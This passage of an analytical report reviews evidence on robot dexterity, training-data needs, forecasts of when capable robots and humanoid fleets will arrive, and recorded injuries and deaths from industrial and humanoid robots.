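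The company tested its own system and does not report how many attempts it made. If it made ten attempts at a task, for example, five successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The gap between 52% and zero is still large enough to show that skills learned on other tasks carried over.

Holson had expected window cleaning and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, and handling keys and socks to require hands with many fingers. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him conceding that he was wrong: "PI solved all of them with pure vision and pincer grippers." His concession is more convincing because he works with Brooks, who had cited the list of tasks as evidence of what robots could not do.

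The result is weaker evidence against Brooks's claim about deployment. To get from 52% to 99.9%, the level that Brooks's slides treat as ready for customers, the robots would have to fail 480 times less often. Brooks expects that to take more than ten years from the first laboratory demonstration. Physical Intelligence also used fixed arms for some tasks, so the results are better evidence about handling objects than about humanoids. In the key task, the robot picked the key up from a table. Nobody had claimed Holson's stricter version, in which the robot receives the key in one hand and must turn it round and use it with that hand alone.

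The gripper on Physical Intelligence's robots was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange unaided. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg, two of the company's researchers, argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that intelligence, not hardware, has held robotics back. But these failures suggest that hardware will limit robots too, at least until the company builds a slimmer gripper. A more elaborate hand is not necessarily more useful, though. In 2008, Holson worked on a robot with a 22-jointed hand on one arm and a large two-fingered gripper on the other, and he used the gripper for most remote-controlled tasks because the hand was so hard to control.

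Some readers complained that the robots had waved a sponge around without cleaning anything, so Holson's second list includes a ketchup spill that the robot must remove completely. Other new tasks include catching a thrown egg, hammering a nail flush with the wood, throwing a yo-yo, sorting a hand of cards and putting a cover on a duvet. Several require speed or finger movements that a pincer gripper can't easily make, so they test Brooks's argument better than the first list did. Holson has dropped the rule about normal-speed video because companies kept speeding up their footage.

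Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that robots at a competition broke records in sprints and other sports but struggled with practical tasks such as driving nails. Competitions are useful evidence because companies cannot choose which attempts the public sees. Brooks would predict the difficulty with nails, because hammering depends more on force and timing than folding a towel does.

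### Human video and touch sensors

Brooks most strongly attacks the plan to have robots learn from video of people, which Holson's tasks did not test. Physical Intelligence addressed this plan in a December 2025 post on how robot models become able to learn from human video as they grow. This fits with the *EgoLoAF* results on converted first-person footage and with Figure's home tests, where data on human behaviour brought a large gain.

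These results strongly suggest that human video can help robots learn, but none of them shows that video is enough. The models in both *EgoLoAF* and the Physical Intelligence work also had robot data available. In Figure's household chores, a loose grip does no harm and what is happening is visible to a camera.

Brooks criticised Figure for leaving out touch, and the company added it within months. Its Helix 02 control system, introduced after Physical Intelligence's results, uses touch readings as well as vision. This is some evidence for his view, although Figure may have added the sensors because they help a little, not because the robot would fail without them.

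University groups are working on ways to record touch during training. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that won a best-paper award at a robotics workshop in 2025. The operator wears a glove with a robot hand mounted parallel to their own, about 10 centimetres away. The robot's fingers move with the operator's and touch the object, and sensors in the robot hand record the contact. The operator feels some of the resistance through the joints but, as Brooks notes in a correction to his essay, doesn't feel the touch signals themselves. The recording links each movement to what the robot's sensors registered, which no video of a bare human hand can do.

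Holson also mentions the Toyota Research Institute, which uses a large training rig to teach robots to control force, and Meta, which has worked on cameras inside robot fingers. A camera behind a soft fingertip can turn touch into images by recording how the surface deforms when pressed against something. That could partly answer Brooks's complaint that touch has no suitable data format, because neural networks already handle images well. It would not give robots counterparts to the sensors that people have in their muscles, arms and the rest of the body.

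In the missing experiment, a laboratory would train one model with touch readings and another without them, using the same robot and demonstrations, and compare them on tasks that require delicate or changing force. If touch raised the success rate from 50% to 75%, about 60 attempts with each model would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting an improvement from 90% to 95% would take more than 400 attempts with each. Demonstration videos usually show one success, so they cannot establish whether touch improves performance.

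### Goldberg's data gap

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots but questions how soon. Large vision-language models learn from text and images that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view. A robot model needs video paired with the commands that moved the robot, and the largest such dataset reported by August 2025 covered about one year. The 10,000 hours of data used to train π0, for example, come to 1.1 years. If developers kept adding one year of data each year, they would need about 100,000 years to match ChatGPT's training data.

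The figure comes from turning tokens into reading time. Goldberg cites a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence for the conversion, and a rough version is easy to reproduce. Suppose that a model learns from 15 trillion tokens, that a token is three-quarters of a word, and that a person reads 250 words a minute without stopping (all illustrative):

15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 45 billion minutes, or about 86,000 years

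Goldberg sees problems with both obvious shortcuts, simulation and online video. Simulators work well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but the gap between simulation and reality makes them unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg doesn't expect software to recover precise finger movements from it in the foreseeable future.

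Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that already do useful work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, recorded 22 years of data in four years from machines that sorted 100 million parcels. Goldberg also gives this total as 200,000 hours, or about 500 parcels an hour. The machines combine learned models with conventional engineering, and a person helps when one drops a parcel, which happens a few times an hour. Goldberg hopes that each skill will pay for the data to learn a related one, as when Ambi moved from sorting parcels to stacking them. Like Brooks, he has an interest in his own argument, since Ambi sells this approach.

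The assumption that only one year of data is collected each year is already false. In April 2026, the American start-up Generalist announced GEN-1, a robot model that learned from more than half a million hours (57 years) of physical interaction, according to the investor-research firm Sacra. Part of the data came from devices worn by people doing everyday activities, so Goldberg would probably not count all of it as robot data.

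Growth matters more than the starting point. If the total grows by a factor of G each year, the time needed to get from d years of data to D years is

ln(D ÷ d) ÷ ln(G)

The first row below is Goldberg's calculation, and the others change its assumptions. Apart from the 57 years, the changed values are illustrative.

| Assumptions | Data needed | Data at the start | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
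| One more year of data each year | 100,000 years | 1 year | 100,000 years |
| The total doubles every year | 100,000 years | 1 year | 17 years |
| The total doubles every year, from GEN-1's level | 100,000 years | 57 years | 11 years |
| Same growth, but robots need only 1% as much data | 1,000 years | 57 years | 4 years |
| 100,000 working robots each record 2,000 hours a year | 100,000 years | 57 years | 4 years |
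| Same robots, but nine-tenths of the recordings are repetition | 100,000 years | 57 years | 44 years |

On the middle forecast path, more than 100,000 humanoids would be in service before 2030. But a robot that moves the same container all day adds little new data after the first week, and most humanoids now in use do nothing as varied as housework. The last row is therefore closer to what today's robots could provide. Goldberg describes the problem as circular, because general-purpose robots could collect varied data, but developers need that data to build them.

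The choice of unit affects the result even more than the growth rate does. According to Scientific American, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated that a child has seen 50 times more data by age four than the largest language models are trained on. By that measure, all of a model's training text equals what a child sees in about a month, so a robot dataset of 57 years would be enormous. Neither unit is satisfactory, because reading time doesn't account for how much a camera records, and LeCun's measure counts repeated views of the same wall as new information.

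Both comparisons also count only the amount of data and ignore earlier training, which Physical Intelligence's results suggest matters for single tasks. Its robots needed only a few hours of new data because they already had general skills. Nobody knows how much general training a robot needs before it can do most manual work, and the 100,000-year figure is a guess based on an analogy with language.

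### What the larger models show

Generalist's GEN-1 results are the strongest published reply to Goldberg. Generalist claims that GEN-1 averages 99% success on tasks where earlier models reached 64%, and that it works about three times as fast. Each result required one hour of robot data. Generalist describes these as "simple physical tasks" and says that GEN-1 cannot solve all tasks.

Elite Robots (2026), which supplied robot arms for the project, reports more than 1,800 block stackings and more than 200 box foldings without a person stepping in. By the 3 ÷ n rule, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 600 for the blocks and one in 67 for the boxes. That is good for a system that learned each task from an hour of data, but below what a production line needs. Both companies also gain from the publicity.

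A better answer to Goldberg would be a scaling curve, which shows how performance changes as the amount of training data grows. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) says that Generalist had presented its previous model, GEN-0, as proof that such curves exist in robotics, with more data and computing producing better results. In language models, errors often follow a power law. If failures in robotics did the same, then

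failure rate = A × D^(−α)

where D is the amount of data, A is a constant and α sets how quickly the extra data pays off. To reduce the 44% failure rate in Figure's home tests to 1%, the robots would need about 1,900 times as much data if α were 0.5, and nearly 4 million times as much if α were 0.25 (both illustrative). Going from GEN-1's 57 years to 100,000 years is an increase of about 1,750 times. Closing Goldberg's gap would therefore be almost enough in the first case and hopelessly inadequate in the second. The exponent matters far more than the existence of a curve, and an exponent measured on boxes and blocks might not hold for shirts and oranges.

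Success at the developer's own site is also weak evidence that a robot will work in new places. According to Sacra, Generalist recreates a customer's task in its own facility, with the customer's parts, and adapts the model there. That is a sensible way to sell to factories, where the station stays the same, but it doesn't show how GEN-1 would perform in a room that nobody had prepared.

Robot models have performed worse in outside tests than in the results companies report. In the test that Kadam and Parsa cite, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once testers moved the objects slightly, apparently because they had learned where to reach more than what to reach for. The newer π0.5 did better, so the weakness was shrinking, but the test used a simulator and models older than π0.6 and GEN-1. Figure's home tests are the most relevant evidence of how robots perform in real rooms, but they come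 from the company that built the robots.

Goldberg repeated his argument in a January 2026 interview with Jim Euchner, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, before GEN-1 appeared. GEN-1 weakens his argument about factory tasks that stay the same, where an hour of new data can apparently be enough. It does less to weaken his argument about homes and other varied places.

### What would settle each point

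| Claim | Evidence so far | Result that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks such as using a key or spreading peanut butter require touch or many fingers | Refuted for single successes | Reliable performance over hundreds of attempts, without touch |
| Robots cannot learn manual skills from human video | Refuted for simple tasks, if the companies' results hold | A robot trained only on human video that handles fragile, slippery or hidden objects |
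| Human-level dexterity requires touch | Stands, but without a direct test on robots | The same model with and without touch readings |
| Robots will lack enough data for many decades | Refuted if it assumes constant collection, otherwise open | A scaling curve for varied tasks, with its exponent |
| Skills will carry over to unfamiliar places | Partly supported | Tests by outsiders in rooms the developer has never seen |
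| No humanoid with minimal dexterity will be profitable before late 2035 | Stands, with Digit as a possible exception | Audited accounts from a customer that keeps such robots without subsidy |

An outside group could run most of these tests within a year. It would choose the rooms and objects after the developer had finished training, run every model on the same robot without telling the judges which model was in control, and publish every attempt. With 100 attempts per model, a measured success rate of 90% would be accurate to within about six percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a model that usually succeeds from one that succeeds half the time.

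Even if Brooks is right about human-like hands, his forecast may be a poor guide to when physical AI becomes risky. He expects large markets for special-purpose grippers that handle fruit, clothing or small mechanical parts, and thinks they are a likelier route to useful dexterity than copying the human hand. A supply chain could come to depend on many such machines even if no single robot could do what a nine-year-old does. Clumsy robots can also injure people as easily as skilful ones. His prediction for 2036 is therefore a much stronger reason to expect slow progress towards one robot that replaces any manual worker than to expect the same delay for robots in general.

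## What expert forecasts, self-driving cars and faster AI progress suggest about timing

The dispute over dexterity leaves open when robots will be able to do most manual work, so a funder needs other evidence about timing. Panels of forecasters have estimated dates. The history of self-driving cars suggests later dates, while models in which AI speeds up robotics, or robots build more robots, allow for much earlier ones.

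### Surveys and prediction platforms

The main expert surveys cover AI in general, and some leave out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047.

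The panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could therefore meet the definition without being able to do any physical task. Useful robots could also arrive before AGI, because many manual jobs require much less ability than the definition does.

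The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task, including manual ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the median researcher expected a 50% chance of it by 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts. In a similar 2022 survey, the median date was 2060. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys probably explains much of the shift, though progress in chatbots is weak evidence about progress in robot hands. The review also warns that the answers depend substantially on how the questions are worded, and that experts disagree widely. In 2025, a quarter of the LEAP experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

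LEAP has also asked about three scenarios for 2030, which do mention robots. In the "slow" scenario, household robots make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, more slowly than most people and with occasional human guidance. In the "rapid" scenario, according to the blog Bayesian Investor, robots can help in any home or factory in the world. The blog's author gave that scenario a 49% chance, while the panel gave it 23% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

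The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* calls even the slow scenario extremely aggressive. Another, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, notes that an optimistic Morgan Stanley analyst expects a general-purpose household humanoid to take another decade. But a robot that loads some dishwashers with help is far from general-purpose, which weakens the comparison. A bigger problem is that each scenario combines robots with other achievements. The rapid scenario also requires AI that surpasses all freelance programmers and clerical workers and writes prize-worthy books, so the 23% is not a forecast about robots alone.

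Metaculus, a platform where anyone can enter and update predictions, has more concrete questions, but few people answer them. In October 2025, 53 forecasters expected a "reliable and general household robot" in August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038 (Metaculus, 2024). The forecast for a robot that can change a nappy was July 2041. Many buyers would expect a general household robot to be able to change a nappy, so the nine-year gap mostly reflects how loosely people use the word "general".

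Nineteen forecasters on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* expected a robot to build one on its own by August 2030. On Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot …*, forecasters' estimate of the chance of a general-purpose robot that learns from video and costs less than $20,000 before 2030 rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. Many humanoids already cost less than $20,000, so the uncertainty is mainly about learning from video.

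Metaculus' sales forecast deserves little weight. In *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 people expected 3.47 million humanoids to be sold for domestic tasks before 2031, but even Bank of America's forecast implies only about 2.4 million by then for all uses.

Scientific reviews are more cautious about hardware. *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, reports a belief that major hardware breakthroughs need another 15 years of research. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) lists cost, complexity, energy use, safety and the quality of training data as obstacles to wide use of humanoids, but gives no date.

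### How well forecasters have done so far

Most forecasts of AI software have underestimated its progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

The LEAP panel has had the same trouble. The research group METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that the best model completes 80% of the time. This stood at 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours, so 84% of the expected rise had happened within three weeks. The institute itself says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future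 of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasts about robots have a more mixed record. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks reviews his prediction from eight years ago that no robot would carry packages from a van into a house before 2028. He has still seen no plausible demonstration of this. He also hasn't seen a solid demonstration of a robot helping an elderly person out of bed, washing them or helping them use the toilet, and he says he was too optimistic about research funding for such care. His success is less impressive than it sounds, because a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if progress is fast. By contrast, robots completed nearly all of Holson's household tasks more than a year sooner than he expected.

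Sceptics have also underestimated investment in humanoids, which rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* says that its own forecast was right about the product but wrong about how much capital it would attract.

Software forecasts predicted dates that were too late. This matters for any robot forecast that treats AI models as the main obstacle, but a funder should not move every robot date earlier for this reason alone.

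### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for an AI system that controls a heavy machine among people. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns about a car that drove itself on a motorway outside Munich. Twenty years later, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the Urban Challenge, a contest that persuaded many people that such cars could be practical. In 2012 Brooks rode safely on a public highway in a forerunner of Waymo, Google's driverless taxi service.

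Companies then promised self-driving taxis. Brooks replied in January 2018 with predicted dates that he thinks many readers found very pessimistic. He predicted, for example, that these taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo operated in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. It has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, 14 years after Brooks's first ride and 39 years after the Munich talk.

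Expansion has had setbacks. General Motors suspended its rival service, Cruise, in late 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. It closed the service in December 2024. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

Waymo's cars also depend on people. Brooks describes three groups: customer agents passengers can call, remote staff who instruct the cars, for example to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who close doors that passengers left open. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether driverless taxis make money.

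A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much the service relied on this help. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm the decision. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or about seven each if Brooks's estimate of 1,000 cars on the road is right. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

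As an illustration, suppose 1,000 machines each need one minute of help every ten hours. On average, fewer than two helpers are busy. If an unusual event makes every machine need a minute of help every ten minutes, the company needs 100 helpers. A robot fleet with remote operators could run short of them in the same way, even if its average intervention rate was low.

### Where a humanoid differs from a car

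The comparison with self-driving cars is too pessimistic for robots in fenced cells. A driverless car has to handle whatever happens on the road, and stopping suddenly on a motorway can cause a crash. A slow robot on a wheeled base can usually stop and wait. For illustration, a 2,000-kilogram car at 30 metres a second has 900,000 joules of kinetic energy, about 26,000 times as much as a 70-kilogram robot moving at 1 metre a second. A factory can also choose a single task, hold the lighting constant and keep people out, which gives it more control than a taxi service has over city streets.

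Brooks says his own company's mobile warehouse robots work across North America without remote operators, and a worker who wants one out of the way can grab it and redirect it. These robots show that a simple machine can be widely deployed without constant human help, but a humanoid would have to do more, because it would also need to handle varied objects.

In other ways, a humanoid's task is harder than a self-driving car's. A car mainly has to steer, accelerate and brake without hitting anything. A robot that cooks or cleans must control dozens of joints while constantly touching things. Cutting the power to a walking humanoid does not make it safe, because it falls over. Homes also have no fences to keep children and pets away from the robot.

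Self-driving cars are therefore a better guide to household humanoids than to factory ones. At the pace of self-driving cars, a limited paid service with remote helpers would arrive in about 2040 if the robot demonstrations of 2026 correspond to Brooks's 2012 ride, or in 2045 if they correspond to the DARPA challenge. Both comparisons are inexact, but they put wide household use after the mid-2030s.

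### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks argues that people make bad forecasts because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds:

- **Research** takes ten to twenty years, or longer, to turn a new idea into solid laboratory demonstrations.
- **Hype** can build within months. Once a method works, variations on it appear every six months or so, and outsiders take these for the speed of the whole field.
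- **Deployment at scale** typically takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware.
- **Economic change** takes over 50 years of continuous use at scale, as with electricity in homes and shipping containers.

Robot mapping shows how the first process can overlap with the third. In 1985 Brooks and a French team separately realised that a robot could correct errors in its map when it recognised a place it had visited before. Brooks says in *Deployment at scale takes decades* that the idea took 30 years to start becoming practical. Hundreds of researchers improved the mathematics, but wide use also had to wait for cheap chips that other industries had paid to develop.

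A commenter on Brooks's post about time scales asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, especially with generative AI. Brooks replied that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake in every example he had given. His reply doesn't settle the question, because he chose the examples himself and some recent hardware has spread much faster. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that makers built 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, up from a few thousand a few years earlier. The war in Ukraine raised production of small first-person-view drones from workshop scale to more than 2 million a year.

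SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket offers a middle case. Its total number of launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, which surprised Brooks, who calls it a very high rate for any complex technology. If the total number of humanoids delivered grew that fast from about 66,000 at the end of 2026, it would reach 1.2 million by the end of 2035, below UBS's forecast of 2 million.

### How AI could speed up robotics research

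Brooks's examples all come from a time when people did the research. AI systems could shorten it by writing control software, designing parts and choosing experiments, but robots must still be built and tested in the physical world. If f is the share of a project that AI can speed up and s is how many times faster it does that part, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

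Suppose a ten-year project is half thinking and programming and half physical work, and AI does the first half ten times faster (all figures here are illustrative). The project then takes 5.5 years. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave five years of physical work. If thinking and programming make up 80% of the project instead, the same speed-up shortens it to 2.8 years. The physical share therefore matters more than how clever the AI becomes, and better simulators would help by reducing that share.

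Researchers disagree about whether better AI could do most manual work with the robot bodies that exist now. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one speaker suggests that AI good enough to operate today's bodies might soon have many of them to control. Another replies that today's humanoids are far worse than people at handling objects. Physical Intelligence's results with simple grippers support the first speaker for some tasks, but its trouble with sleeves and oranges supports the second.

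### How fast the fleet could grow

Once a robot can do useful work, manufacturers still have to build it in large numbers. Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid production doubled every six months from 2022 to 2025. If that growth continued, manufacturers would build about 75 million humanoids in 2031. They distrust this projection because the trend started from very few robots and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

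With a doubling time of d years, a fleet that starts with N₀ robots reaches

N₀ × 2^(t ÷ d)

after t years. The example below starts with 66,000 humanoids at the end of 2026, ignores retirements and doubles the fleet every six months. It then limits yearly deliveries by the supply of reducers, the gears that trade a motor's speed for turning force. Denain and Rivière calculate that all the world's current output of the scarcest types would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year. They consider a doubling of reducer output by 2028 and a quadrupling by 2030 reasonable minimums. The limit for 2029 is an interpolation.

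| Year | Fleet without limits | Deliveries required | Limit from reducers | Fleet with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 264,000 | 198,000 | 500,000 | 264,000 |
| 2028 | 1.1 million | 0.8 million | 1 million | 1.1 million |
| 2029 | 4.2 million | 3.2 million | 1.4 million | 2.5 million |
| 2030 | 16.9 million | 12.7 million | 2 million | 4.5 million |

The reducer shortage alone cuts the 2030 fleet by almost three-quarters. If the fleet doubled only once a year, it would reach just over 1 million in 2030 and reducers would never limit it. Part shortages therefore hardly affect the more cautious forecasts, but they rule out simply extending the recent trend.

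Building factories would add further delay. A new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though a Western carmaker can convert an existing plant in six to ten months. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run them. Companies would have to commit the money for them before knowing whether demand would last.

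Extra robots can shorten some tests but not others. One robot doing a task every minute needs 500 hours to complete the 30,000 error-free attempts that would demonstrate 99.99% reliability, while 100 robots need five hours. But adding robots cannot show within a year how a robot hand will work in its fifth year of ordinary use. A larger fleet also records more training data, though much of it is repetitive.

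Denain and Rivière also consider a sudden surge in demand, in which robots become useful for a huge range of tasks at the end of 2027 and money is no longer a constraint. Producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 then seems clearly achievable to them, and 5 to 10 million seems plausible, but they think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They compare this with the Second World War, when growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year, but building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing still took four years.

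### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that help to build more robots, because such robots would matter only after many capable ones were in use. *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, focuses on this possibility. It predicts that rapid industrial growth will start after AI has begun to accelerate its own development, and will at first proceed more slowly than that acceleration.

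The first stage needs no new robots because AI systems direct human workers. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that output per worker could double, better-run organisations could triple output again, and twice as many people could do manual work. Together, these changes would raise physical output to about ten times today's level. AI-directed robots then replace the workers and build more robot factories. In a final, more speculative stage, very small machines take over production. Forethought thinks physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks.

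A simple model shows what determines the speed of the robot stage. Suppose that each robot works H hours a year and spends a share q of them making robots. Building one more robot, including its share of new mines, factories and power stations, takes h hours, and each robot lasts L years. The fleet's doubling time is then

ln 2 ÷ (H × q ÷ h − 1 ÷ L)

As an illustration, if each robot works 6,000 hours a year, takes 5,000 robot-hours to build and lasts five years, a fleet that only builds robots doubles in about eight months. If the fleet spends half its time on work for other customers, doubling takes 21 months. If it spends a sixth of its time building robots, it makes just enough to replace those that wear out.

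AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses input-output tables, the US government's accounts of what each industry buys from the others. It estimates that the physical output of a fully automated economy would double about once a year, compared with once every few decades now. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview about the estimate, its author calls his assumptions conservative and says the result holds even under heavy regulation. The estimate applies only once robots can do all the work in every industry. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, the number of people available would limit growth.

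The date therefore depends on when AGI arrives and how soon capable robots follow. Suppose AGI arrives at the end of 2039, the year by which LEAP's median expert gives it a 25% chance, and automation takes three more years and starts with 10 million robots. If the fleet then doubles every year, it reaches a billion in mid-2049, about when Morgan Stanley expects a billion without any such explosion. If AGI arrives at the end of 2030 and the process starts three years later with 3 million robots, the fleet reaches a billion in 2042. Apart from the 2039 AGI date and the yearly doubling, these inputs are illustrative. If each doubling took 20% less time than the one before, the second case would reach a billion more than four years earlier.

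Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop in which robots mine materials and build factories that make chips for training better AI systems. Forethought thinks an extremely sudden jump is unlikely because there are delays at each step.

### Why the dates differ

The methods estimate different things, and most depend on an assumption about when robots become capable.

| Method | Assumption | Result |
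|---|---|---|
| Market forecasts, middle path | Growth is steady between the published forecasts | 7.5 million humanoids in use at the end of 2035 |
| Metaculus | None stated | Reliable household robot in 2032 (range 2029–2038) |
| Self-driving cars | Robots in 2026 are where cars were in 2012 | Limited household service with remote help in about 2040 |
| Brooks's time scales | A well-engineered robot is ready in 2030 | Mass adoption after 2050, economic change after 2080 |
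| Surge in demand | Robots become widely useful at the end of 2027 | 1.5–10 million humanoids made a year by the end of 2030 |
| Robots building robots | AGI arrives at the end of 2030 or of 2039 | A billion robots in about 2042 or 2049 |

Much of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement about when robots will become capable and how long they will then take to reach mass use. If capable robots arrive in either 2030 or 2040, and mass use follows either 3 or 20 years later, the possible dates for mass use are 2033, 2043, 2050 and 2060. The speed of adoption changes the date by 17 years, while the arrival of capable robots changes it by 10. Better AI models could bring capable robots sooner without shortening adoption by nearly as much.

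Given manufacturers' recent record, 20 years seems too long for simple robots in controlled workplaces, provided that the robots pay for themselves. Homes and whole supply chains are more like city streets, where cars that could drive well in 2012 still need human help. A single date for "robots" therefore can't cover both a machine that moves boxes behind a fence and one that can look after a stranger's house, since the two are at least a decade apart.

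## What is known about harm from robots in use

The best evidence of how dangerous robots will be comes from accidents, not from forecasts of when robots will become common. Nearly all recorded accidents involve industrial robots. For humanoids, the evidence so far is only a few videos, press reports and lawsuits.

### Deaths and injuries from industrial robots

In 1979, a robot arm that retrieved parts at a car plant struck and killed a worker, the first such death in the United States. The robot kept working, and nobody found the worker for 30 minutes. Layne (2023) describes this case in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* and counts 41 deaths in that period, or about 1.6 a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' census of fatal work injuries has no separate code for robots, so he searched its written accounts for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and checked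 each match.

Fixed robots accounted for 34 of the deaths and mobile ones for seven. At least 24 people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, describes one such death from March 2018. A 63-year-old employee adjusted a sensor in a robot cell and had the operator restart the machines to check the repair. The employee watched two cycles, then stepped into one robot's area during the third, and the arm, apparently following its program, came down on the employee's head.

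Other records cover injuries that people survived. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) analysed severe injury reports to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Injuries from fixed robots were mainly severed fingers and broken bones in the head and torso, while those from mobile robots were mainly broken legs and feet. In *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) studied insurance claims, most of them for minor injuries. The Korean total comes from *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*.

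| Records | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| US census of fatal work injuries | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths |
| OSHA severe injury reports | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents, 93 injuries |
| Ohio workers' compensation claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims |
| Accidents to robot operators in Korea | 2009–2019 | 369 accidents |

"Robot-related" is a broad label in these records. About a fifth of the Ohio claims were for overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting a robot part, and in 202 claims the robot had no power. About half of the $8.3 million in costs came from claims by six workers who could never return to any job.

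Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped. But they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all the companies. A shrinking workforce could also have reduced the number of claims.

Robot-related deaths in the United States stayed roughly constant, with 19 in the first half of the period Layne studied and 22 in the second. Over nearly the same years, yearly robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot therefore probably fell, although much of that growth was in other countries.

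### Incidents with humanoids and delivery robots

In June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a small child in the stomach during a martial-arts show in Xinjiang, China. Mandiner's *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (2026) reports that the robot was probably a Unitree G1 and that local media said the child was not seriously injured. Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". If so, the robot performed its routine correctly, and the organisers had let a child stand too close.

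Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) describes two more cases. During a demonstration in China, a humanoid kicked its developer and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt. In an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a humanoid, which then moved towards him and made several kicking movements until staff stopped it. The Saratov video doesn't show whether the robot chose to attack, since its program, its contact sensors or a remote operator could all have caused the same movements.

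More serious claims about humanoids come from a lawsuit by Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety. He says the company dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots could fracture a human skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure calls the allegations false and says it dismissed him for poor performance. Force measurements from Figure's tests would be far better evidence than either side's statement.

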